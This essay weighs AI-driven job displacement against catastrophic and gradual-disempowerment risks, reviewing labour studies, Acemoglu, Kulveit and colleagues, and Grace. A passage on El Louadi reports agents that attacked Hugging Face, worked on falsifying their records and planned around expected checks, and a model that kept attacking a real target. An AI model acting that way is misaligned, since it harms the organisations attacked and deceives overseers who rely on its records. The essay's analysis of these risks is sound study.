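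Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump in the summer of 2026, and it didn't rise significantly compared with either of the other groups. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking, the unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still didn't increase significantly in 2026.

In an analysis published on 14 October, the Budget Lab, a research group at Yale University, found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. It also found no clear sign that changes in the mix of occupations had followed the arrival of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

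These results are compatible with the Stanford study, which measured something different. Suppose a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a restaurant. Fairlie and Wu would count her as employed, but her absence from programming adds to the gap the Stanford study found. AI could be closing off some careers to young people without leaving many of them unemployed. That would still be a loss, since a job in a restaurant may pay less and won't teach her to program.

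The starting date also affects the result. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compares employment in 480 occupations in 2017–19 with 2023–26, and finds that exposed occupations grew faster, almost entirely because more men were working in them. The hiring boom after the pandemic lockdowns fell between those two periods, so an occupation could have grown a lot by 2022, shrunk a little since then, and still show growth in Pew's figures.

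Some of the disagreement is harder to explain. Economists at the Dallas Fed, using survey data up to September 2025, found that neither layoffs nor slower job-finding among the unemployed explained the decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. Kaymak, however, found that job-finding had slowed in these occupations. He had later data and wasn't studying only the young, but it is unclear whether this explains the difference.

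Together, the studies make it likely that employers are hiring fewer young people for some kinds of office work, and AI is probably part of the reason. They don't show technological unemployment, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they found no widespread job displacement.

### The order of events so far

Some hazardous capabilities have appeared without mass unemployment. In 2026, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber capabilities, and AI agents broke into real organisations' computers. That same year, new claims for unemployment benefits fell to their lowest level in more than fifty years.

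This fits Karnofsky's argument but doesn't confirm it. He compared AI that can replace scientists with AI that can make people unemployable, and neither exists yet. The break-ins were not catastrophes, so the events of 2026 don't show that a catastrophe would come before mass job loss.

Developers also find out about dangerous capabilities much sooner than economists find out about job losses. OpenAI can test a model for hacking skills as soon as training ends. The same model affects employment figures only after companies adopt it and decide they need fewer people. Economists then have to wait for enough data to separate its effect from that of interest rates. Even if one model caused both kinds of harm, people would probably discover the hacking first.

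AI adoption is far from complete. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 25% of US business establishments use AI. Anthropic's researchers compared what AI could do in theory with what people were using its chatbot for, and found that actual use covered about a third of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn't caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing* reports that the researchers expect this gap to last for years because of legal constraints, the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems and the need for human oversight.

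Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that jobs are safe, and even weaker evidence that AI isn't dangerous. If developers and governments prevent the worst uses of AI while it becomes reliable enough for ordinary employers, mass job loss could still come before any catastrophe.

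## Why do some treat job displacement as the central concern?

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, thinks few Americans have lost their jobs to AI so far. But in elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*, his top worries about AI are still job losses, inequality and the erosion of democracy. He says nobody can rule out a machine that kills everyone, but he doesn't consider it the main threat.

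Senator Blumenthal ranked the dangers similarly at the 2023 hearing. Acemoglu gives much more detailed reasons, and his argument doesn't depend on a jobs crisis having already started.

### Harm that people can measure

Some people focus on job displacement because it can be measured. Economists can count how many young programmers a company hires, and a Swedish trade union could look up how many white-collar workers had registered as unemployed. A government that tries a remedy can check a few years later whether it helped. Nobody can measure human extinction or check remedies for it this way, because it has never happened and could happen only once.

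El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, separates the AI risks that researchers can observe from those he says nobody has observed. He puts job displacement, bias and concentrated power in the first group, and misaligned superintelligence and runaway self-improvement in the second. Concentrated power worries him most, but he wants governments to deal with the whole first group before turning to the second.

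This argument is weak because the largest job losses are forecasts too. El Louadi calls job displacement "documented" and gives its current impact as more than 300 million jobs at risk, but a job at risk is one that someone still holds and AI might take over. Acemoglu is more careful in *Harms of AI*. He concedes that there is no conclusive evidence that the costs he describes are imminent or substantial, and argues for understanding them before they become hard to reverse. People who worry about extinction give much the same reason for studying that risk.

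The forecasts also vary widely. Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* cites a London School of Economics review of 74 studies, in which estimates of AI's effect on employment ranged from a 20% fall to a 25% rise. It also reports Acemoglu's warning that unemployment could triple within ten years if governments do nothing. Tripling the US rate of late 2026 would bring it to about 12%.

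Yet Acemoglu also estimates that companies will be able to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably over the coming decade. If all of that automation led to job losses and no new work appeared, unemployment would rise by about five percentage points, to 9%. A tripling of unemployment would therefore seem to require more capable AI than he expects. In an interview reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he similarly says that really large productivity gains from automation would take "something close to AGI".

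The argument from observable harm works best for modest harms, such as fewer openings for graduates. Predictions of permanent mass joblessness depend on the same premise as many catastrophe scenarios, that somebody will build AI far more capable than today's.

### Income, status and bargaining power

Acemoglu counts as working class anyone who lives mostly on earnings from work, rather than on investments or family money. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), he agrees that this includes MIT professors, but barely. By this definition, the vast majority of people are working class, and anything that lowers the value of work harms them.

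He explains the harm through labour's share of income, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers. When machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to their owners. Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods a year and pays $62 million in wages. After automating, it sells $130 million and pays $70 million. Its workers are paid more in total, but their share has fallen from 62% to 54%.

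Pay can also fall outright. Acemoglu says this happened to people in jobs such as welding and painting when factories brought in robots in the 1990s and 2000s. The appearance of new kinds of work has usually protected workers. He cites research by the economist David Autor and others, and says that 40–50% of the work Americans do today involves tasks that emerged in the decades after the Second World War.

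In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) fear that AI companies are putting their effort into replacing workers and neglecting to create new tasks for them. They blame poor incentives and a widespread belief in automation for its own sake. They think AI could instead help people learn skills faster and do work they couldn't do before. If they are right, job displacement is partly a result of choices companies are making now, which is a reason to give it attention early.

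Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts the podcast, objects that American wages are high and that labour's share of income has slipped only from 62% to 60%, once pay in company stock is included. He also cites a French study that found automation had not reduced labour's share. Acemoglu replies that national totals reflect other technologies as well as automation, and that studies of individual firms and industries do show a decline.

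Cowen's figures are a good reason to doubt that past automation made workers as a whole poorer. They are less reassuring about human-level AI, which could do most of the new office tasks in addition to the old ones.

Workers can lose bargaining power even if they keep their jobs. An employee who asks for a raise relies on the cost of replacing her. If software could do her job for $60,000 a year, her employer has little reason to pay her more than that, even if it never buys the software. Unemployment figures would not show this loss.

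Status is harder to measure than wages. Acemoglu talks about people who feel dispensable and have no dignity at work, and a government payment could replace their wages without changing that.

### Joblessness, power and democracy

Acemoglu told Fortune in June 2026 that there could be a revolution if 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find work, because "wherever that has happened in the past, you've had revolutions". In an interview two months later, he said liberal democracy could not survive if half or more of the population were jobless and felt dispensable (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*).

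Both statements depend on conditions that the United States is far from meeting. Acemoglu also admits that revolutions are unpredictable and that he has no idea how social media might change the reaction of young people who can't find work.

Another part of his political argument, from the Oman Observer column *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), doesn't involve job losses. He asks readers to imagine that AGI arrives in some year T, perhaps 2040, and that AI systems don't act on their own until then. A year before T, AI is already extremely capable, but people still control it. He calls whoever is in charge Corporation X. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy, it could use its AI to do so, and no research on aligning AGI would stop it. It could also damage democracy unintentionally, for instance by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to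 work.

Acemoglu focuses mainly on labour, but he also warns of a danger close to an AI-enabled coup, which many writers who focus mainly on catastrophe take seriously too. He concludes that governments need much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies.

The column gives good reason to worry about Corporation X, but it doesn't show that the danger from misaligned AI is small. A country could survive the year before T and still lose control of its AI the year after. The argument also relies on AI becoming extremely capable before it becomes autonomous. In 2026, agents well short of superintelligence broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Acemoglu allows for early autonomy by moving T to whatever date autonomy arrives, but then AI might be too weak a year before T for Corporation X to do what he describes.

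### Who gains from talk of extinction

Acemoglu thinks some of the attention to superintelligence is hype that brings the industry talent and investment. If people believe a machine could end the world, they may also believe it is worth a lot of money. In a September 2026 essay for the news site Zeteo, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx compares the warnings to the plot of a science fiction film and says people should be cautious about trusting the industry's account of where its technology is heading.

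A column on the technology news site ITWeb adds that companies can use such claims to present themselves as indispensable advisers on their own regulation. It compares them to tobacco companies, which worked to weaken public health measures.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, draw the opposite lesson from tobacco. Industries that want to avoid regulation have usually played down the danger of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. A company that exaggerated the danger would risk frightening politicians into regulating it more. The point about tobacco is sound, though this paper isn't neutral either, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

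Many who give the warnings also have little to gain from higher AI valuations. Marx was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", an accusation that seems unlikely to have been meant to promote them.

Self-interest could also explain warnings about jobs. An AI company that says its product will replace office workers is telling employers they could save on wages. According to Watson, a Financial Times analysis found that the warnings of job losses were coming from Silicon Valley, while most economists disagreed. If a commercial motive is enough to dismiss a warning, then some of the best-known predictions of mass unemployment should be dismissed too. Such a motive is a reason to look for independent evidence in both cases.

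### Disagreeing about probability and about priority

Some critics think catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in Noema, calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" and points to the physical limits such a system would have to overcome. El Louadi also considers a near-term catastrophe from superintelligence unlikely.

Others accept that the risk is real but rank it lower. The ITWeb column says future risks deserve investigation but should not set the agenda. Acemoglu considers AGI a long way off and argues that other dangers would come first even if it were close.

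New evidence about AI systems could in principle settle a disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, but it might not settle one about priorities. Suppose two people agree with Carlsmith's original 5% estimate but disagree about how far to trust benefits that nobody can measure. One wants to pay for alignment research, because lowering the chance of extinction by even one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today. The other wants to pay for retraining, because the people running a retraining scheme can count how many participants found work, whereas nobody could tell whether the alignment research had lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million or not at all.

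An argument that one risk deserves more attention doesn't show that another is unlikely. In the Washington Post, Acemoglu described the harm existing AI was doing and told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, that harm today is no evidence against greater harm later. For example, the hurricanes and wildfires that climate change worsens today don't show that it won't cause famine by 2100. Acemoglu's later column is better on this point because it gives a reason to expect human misuse to come first.

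### El Louadi's claims after 2026

In a paper finished in November 2025, El Louadi argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement or strategic misalignment in AI, and that people had designed every major advance in the field. He also thought that chatbots' flattery of their users showed too much deference to people, rather than the power-seeking that catastrophe scenarios predict.

Later events have weakened his claim about misalignment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and worked on falsifying their records showed at least a simple form of strategic misalignment, because they were pursuing a goal their developers hadn't intended and planning around the checks they expected to face.

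El Louadi could fairly reply that the agents were pursuing a test score, not lasting power. The ITWeb column also argues that recent incidents may reveal exposed passwords and poor supervision rather than superintelligence. Poor security let the agents get as far as they did, but it doesn't explain why they attacked, or why one of Anthropic's models kept attacking a target it had identified as real when another stopped.

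His claim about self-improvement has held up better. Coxon warned in September 2026 that the leading companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, but the warning doesn't show that anyone has built it. Sienicki and Sienicki's October caution about undemonstrated capabilities still applies.

Some of El Louadi's evidence was weak even in 2025. To show diminishing returns, he notes that yearly gains on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose almost fivefold. But no model can score above 100% on MMLU, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. A model that goes from 44% to 60.1% removes 29% of its errors, about the same share as the 30% removed by going from 88% to 91.6%, although the second gain is less than a quarter the size.

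El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. That absence is evidence against the theory only if the theory predicted an explosion within that time. Under the theory, the explosion would start once a machine was better than people at designing machines, and for nearly all of those sixty years no computer came close. He accepts that his data don't rule out faster progress in future.

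### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, cites the editorial as an example of critics wanting to push existential risk aside. The editors' complaint has become known as the distraction argument. It could be correct even if the danger of extinction is real, since people busy with one real problem can neglect another.

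Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, used 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, used 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and the third, in June, used 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, another read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, or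 how much it would matter. In the third experiment, they rated all three.

People who read headlines about existential threats from AI became more worried about those threats. Their rating of AI's ability to cause such a disaster rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, which is evidence against the distraction argument. In the first experiment, the same headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm.

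The second experiment found weak evidence of distraction. People who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But the researchers tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance.

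People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Job losses were among the harms that concerned them most, along with bias and misinformation.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people forget about present harms. It is weaker evidence about years of such coverage, because participants read only five headlines and answered straight away. People can also rate two problems highly without having to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

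Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked at the same question from a campaigner's point of view and tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as disruption to jobs. If so, warnings of extinction do little to distract the public from those harms, and campaigners who fear a catastrophe might even do better to talk about jobs.

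### Legislators' time and research money

A committee that spends time on rogue AI has less time for unemployment, even if its members are worried about both. The Zurich experiments measured public opinion, so they can't show whether rogue AI takes committee time away from unemployment in practice.

Swoboda and colleagues looked in politics for signs that talk of extinction is a distraction. They break the distraction argument into two steps. The first is that such talk has increased hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer discussion towards the future, and led politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

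They find little support for the first step. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that, and may also explain the growth in talk of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The second step assumes that attention is fixed, so one problem can gain it only if another loses it. But they cite evidence that interest in present harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased.

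Their examples show that politicians didn't ignore present harms, but not whether those harms would have received even more attention without the talk of extinction. The California bills they mention also dealt with faked content, and a legislature can act on deepfakes while doing very little for displaced workers.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might pay to clean AI training data, and someone worried about extinction might consider that useless. The distraction argument may be strongest for research, where a grant can pay for only one project. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that people in the field tend to define AI safety by catastrophic risk, and a funder who does so will have little reason to pay for work on jobs.

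## Could job displacement itself lead to a catastrophe?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how job displacement could lead to a catastrophe. In this account, companies, governments and individuals replace human work with AI because each replacement makes sense to whoever chooses it, and people slowly lose their influence over the institutions they depend on. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or escaping from a laboratory.

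### Why institutions serve people now

Economies, cultures and states mostly produce things people want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and partly because none of them can run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

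Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. For example, a person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because she has earned money herself. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and habits that spread from person to person. Some, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, spread because they help people. Harmful ideas spread too, but one that ruined everybody who held it would tend to die out with them. So far this limit has always existed, though many murderous ideologies have arisen despite it.

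States need people to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. Many governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers to obey him, and an AI-enabled coup would remove that check.

### How replacing workers weakens those ties

If AI does most of the work, most wages stop, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Competition makes automation hard to resist, because a company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, but a company can run as many copies of an AI expert as its computers can handle. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, and have few such costs for AI. Students may also avoid training for careers they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer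 people to hire and another reason to automate.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute kind, they can't get what they need to live, even if entertainment is almost free. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop maintaining food supply chains because other customers pay more.

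AI can already write songs and news stories and keep people company. Once AI systems also pass ideas to one another, a harmful idea could spread without relying on healthy people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The character did little harm, and its fame depended on people finding it interesting, so it is only weak evidence that ideas could spread among machines alone.

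A state could come to rely on AI for money, security and administration. It could tax AI companies instead of workers, replace some of its soldiers and police, and have AI draft laws too complicated for citizens to follow. Elections might continue, but politicians would choose among options AI systems had prepared. They would also have less to fear from a strike or a protest.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another moves the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, which would give the state economic power over them. One institution's influence on another can also do harm. For example, AI companies could use their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did, and so protect their right to replace workers.

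The process could begin before many people lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a loan officer approves whatever her AI assistant recommends. She still has her job, but the bank's lending no longer depends on her judgement. If banks that work this way are cheaper to run, they will take business from others. The study doesn't treat all deference to AI as harmful, and a loan officer who follows good advice may serve her customers well.

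Depending on AI is also different from the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. A country that let AI run its hospitals would still be in control if it could return to human management within a year, but it might not be if nobody remembered how to run a hospital.

### States that don't need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops the argument about states. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to serve their ordinary citizens less well than countries with more varied economies do. A government funded by oil doesn't need a well-educated population to raise revenue. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to governments and companies that get their income from AI.

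Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 per pupil and leads the pupil to pay $15,000 more in tax later. The government gains $5,000. If AI does most of the work the pupil would have done, the extra tax might be only $1,000, and the government would lose $9,000. It may still pay for schooling because voters demand it or ministers care about children, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

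The main concern in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of one of the essays, is that if society needs people less, everyone in power will have less reason to care about them, and whoever is already powerful will become harder to challenge. The essay says that many readers thought it was mainly about inequality between rich and poor, which is a narrower concern.

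Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* makes the same case for a wider audience, calling work most people's main bargaining chip. It warns that, in the worst case, governments won't have to care about people and therefore won't. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a government can care about people without having to. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one, and has used much of the oil money for its citizens.

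But Norwegians also work and pay taxes, so their government has always needed them. Every oil state needs its people to some degree, if only to guard the wells. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later. These cases suggest that needing skilled citizens helps make governments treat them better. They can't show how a government would behave if it needed hardly anybody, because no such government has existed.

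### Would people still earn a living?

All of this assumes that AI will greatly reduce what people can earn. Some economists doubt that it will because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a server running AI can write 1,000 reports a day or design 100 machine parts. A person can write ten reports a day, or spend ten days designing one part. The server is better at both. If the person spends a day on design, they add only a tenth of a part. If they write ten reports instead, the server can use the 1% of its day that those reports would have taken to design one more part. Total output is higher when the person writes reports, so they still have useful work to do.

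But her pay may not buy enough food. If the server costs $500 a day to rent, each AI-written report costs $0.50, and nobody will pay her more than that for the same report. Her ten reports can earn her at most $5 a day.

*on comparative advantage and agi* argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, but not what anyone gets paid for it. People still keep horses, but the world has about 40% fewer of them than in 1890, and Europe has about 90% fewer. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough. It is a reply to the writer Noah Smith, who expects plentiful and well-paid jobs.

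Smith's side has a better argument, that computing power may be scarce. The price of a server depends on what else it could be doing. Suppose companies will pay $200 for each machine-part design. A server can then earn $20,000 a day designing parts, so nobody will rent one out for less to write reports. An AI-written report now costs $20, and the person's ten reports are worth up to $200 a day. Her pay rises even though the AI is as good at reports as before, because using a server for reports now means giving up more valuable work (an opportunity cost).

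In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models long-run wages, assuming that AI can eventually do every kind of work with enough computing power and that the supply of computing power keeps growing but is never infinite. In his model, wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. They stay above zero and are higher on average than before human-level AI.

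Even if wages stay the same, workers' share of the economy shrinks towards nothing as computing power grows. Suppose that all the work people do is worth 100 units of computing power. If the economy has another 100 units in its computers, people earn half of all income. If it has 9,900, people earn 1%.

Restrepo also explains why people can't raise their wages by keeping certain jobs for themselves. If only people produced energy, for example, the energy supply would stay limited while everything else grew, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. AI therefore ends up doing any work that growth depends on, although people may do some of it too. People might keep other work, such as crafts or hospitality, to themselves, but employers would automate it if wages rose above the cost of doing so.

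Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a less hopeful conclusion. It argues that if production also needs something investors can't quickly supply more of, adding huge numbers of AI workers will reduce what each worker contributes, and wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. Land is a likely example. Restrepo's model assumes that everything is made from human labour and computing power, so it leaves out the possibility of a land shortage. In practice, data centres and power plants may compete with farms and houses for land, which could raise food prices and rents. Someone who earns $200 a day could no longer afford food and rent if their combined cost rose from $50 to $250 a day.

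Wages might also rise before they fall. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, pay grows as AI takes over more tasks, then collapses before AI has taken over all of them. If that is right, good wages in the early years wouldn't show that workers were safe.

According to the argument from comparative advantage, people will still have paid work once AI is better at everything. This is probably correct, at least while computing power is scarce, but the argument doesn't show that the work would pay enough to live on. Nor would having paid work restore people's influence, since in Restrepo's model they could be richer than today while earning a tiny fraction of the world's income.

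### Living on property instead of wages

Some people who worry about AI consider technological unemployment the main danger. They argue that AI systems that needed human work would have reason to trade with people, or at worst enslave them, but would have no such reason to spare people who had nothing to offer.

Others reply that people who can't compete with AI may still be able to support themselves. Many retired people live well without jobs. Someone who owns a field could have a cheap robot farm it, so better machines would make her richer. As long as everyone respects property, people who own enough can live without wages however good AI becomes. On this view, the danger is that AI systems will take what people own, which is a different problem from unemployment.

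According to this reply, people can lose their wages without losing their means of support. That works for people who own land or shares, but the poorer half of the world's population owns very little. Humanity could survive even if only the owners did, so the reply is a fairly good argument that unemployment alone wouldn't cause extinction. But if billions of people without property starved, that would be a catastrophe even if no AI system had broken a law.

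Owners also need someone to protect their property. If AI systems do the policing, the security of people's claim to their land depends on how well aligned those systems are. People might even give up control legally and willingly, for instance by letting AI manage their investments to get better returns.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to stay powerful when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But aristocrats didn't generally starve, so the example is better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they would die.

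### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually hand the Earth over to AGI and die out as a result. He thought the last people would probably die between 2040 and 2050. His 50% figure is ten times Carlsmith's original estimate for power-seeking AI, and it is a personal judgement, not a calculation.

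Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such a smooth decline is unlikely. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out much of what sociologists know about technological change. In his view, both describe feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, but give too little weight to feedback that would slow the decline, such as workers who lose their jobs and vote for a party that promises to restrict AI.

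Jedlička's argument has some historical support. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural protesters destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. But Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, so they are stronger evidence that people would resist than that they would succeed. He thinks today's workers may have a better chance, because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who know how to organise. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

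Jedlička also argues that people may act before the technology arrives. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could have the opposite effect, because people who expect to lose control might restrict AI and so keep control. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change set off by the expectation of very powerful AI.

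He objects that someone will interrupt the process while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. Much therefore depends on whether mass job loss comes before or after governments can use AI in place of human soldiers and police.

Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union traditionally protects workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so neither would necessarily follow the United States. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country that limits AI would fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the places where people had the least power. Differences between countries would prevent a worldwide loss of control if the cautious countries could stay independent of the others, but not otherwise.

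Jedlička concedes that some futures could still end much as Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government that crushed a revolt might emerge stronger, and a long, quiet decline could come first. He also doesn't offer a method for determining which future is most likely.

The resistance he expects could be dangerous. He imagines one group whose living depends on AI and another that has lost its work or independence to it, each treating the other as an enemy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise lists political instability and the breakdown of society as possible consequences of mass unemployment. Job displacement could then lead to a catastrophe through violence between people, even if AI never takes control.

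Most protests and revolutions kill far fewer people than the several million in Chin's example of a catastrophe. A civil war in a large country could kill that many, especially if both sides had advanced weapons. But mass unemployment doesn't reliably cause civil war, and a government that supported displaced workers would give them less reason to fight.

### Redistribution and AI that defends people

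The most straightforward objection is that voters won't let themselves starve. If AI makes a country much richer, a majority can vote to tax the owners of the AI and share out the money, so people who lose their wages need not lose their income. This objection has a lot in its favour. Retired people in rich democracies do little work and depend heavily on the state, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions, because retired people vote.

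Pensioners are an imperfect comparison because they have working children who would object to a cut, and most workers expect to draw a pension one day. A population in which almost nobody works would have only its votes, its property and any goodwill to rely on. There is also no world government to tax American AI companies for the benefit of workers in Bangladesh, who could lose their export jobs and have no vote in the country where the profits go.

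Whittlestone adds that an income is not the same as power, and Kulveit and colleagues' warning about dependence on the state applies here. A parliament that votes for generous payments this year could cut them in twenty years, when citizens have no work or taxes to withhold. Redistribution is therefore a good way to prevent hunger in countries that remain democratic, but it depends on them staying democratic after one of the main reasons for democracy has weakened.

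Aligned AI systems, meaning ones that reliably do what people want, might help by warning citizens that they are losing influence, explaining complicated laws and negotiating for them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. The objection is that institutions could keep serving people after they no longer need human work, because the AI systems doing that work would serve people.

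Kulveit and colleagues think job displacement could lead to a catastrophe even if each AI system does what its designers intend. For example, an AI system investing a pension fund's money for the best return will move it from food warehouses to data centres if data centres pay better. Thousands of other systems may do the same for their own clients, and a town could lose its food supply even though every system had followed its instructions. A human fund manager might make the same choice today, but the town's residents still have wages to spend, which makes supplying them profitable.

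An AI delegate could foresee this and propose that the funds agree to keep the warehouses open. Whether the funds accepted would depend on what the residents could offer or threaten, and even an excellent delegate couldn't get much for people with nothing to bargain with. Delegates would be most useful while people still had wages, votes and property, because they could help people use that influence to secure laws and ownership rights that would be hard to take away later.

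## Are job loss and catastrophe one problem or two?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people are wrong to treat unemployment and extinction from AI as separate issues. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), she reduces the argument for extinction to three premises: people will build AI that does everything better than they can, they will turn it into agents that independently pursue their own goals, and they will fail to give those agents the right goals.

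People would then have to compete for resources and influence with more capable agents that had other goals. An accountant who lost her job to AI might try to live on her investments, but she would be trading against better investors. If she campaigned for a tax on AI companies, she would face better campaigners. Unemployment would be only the most visible of these losses. Grace expects people to lose in all these ways at once, and she regards an AI system that deliberately killed everyone as an extreme case of the same problem.

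She concedes that each can happen without the other. People could all be out of work and still be safe if AI cared about them in the right way. An extremely capable system could exterminate everyone while they still had jobs. And if people lost only their wages and kept their other sources of influence, she thinks the result would be a huge and painful upheaval but probably not extinction.

Grace compares asking whether job loss or catastrophe worries someone more to asking whether drivers wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. The comparison works for crashes in which going through the windscreen would kill the driver. But people also die in crashes without leaving their seats, and a seatbelt won't help if the car is on fire. Grace claims that the two dangers coincide "in a lot of cases", but she doesn't estimate how many.

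The argument is strongest if AI is better than people at everything. Before that point, an employer may replace a clerk because software is cheaper, even if she does the work better. She could be unable to find a job and still be good at organising her neighbours to vote.

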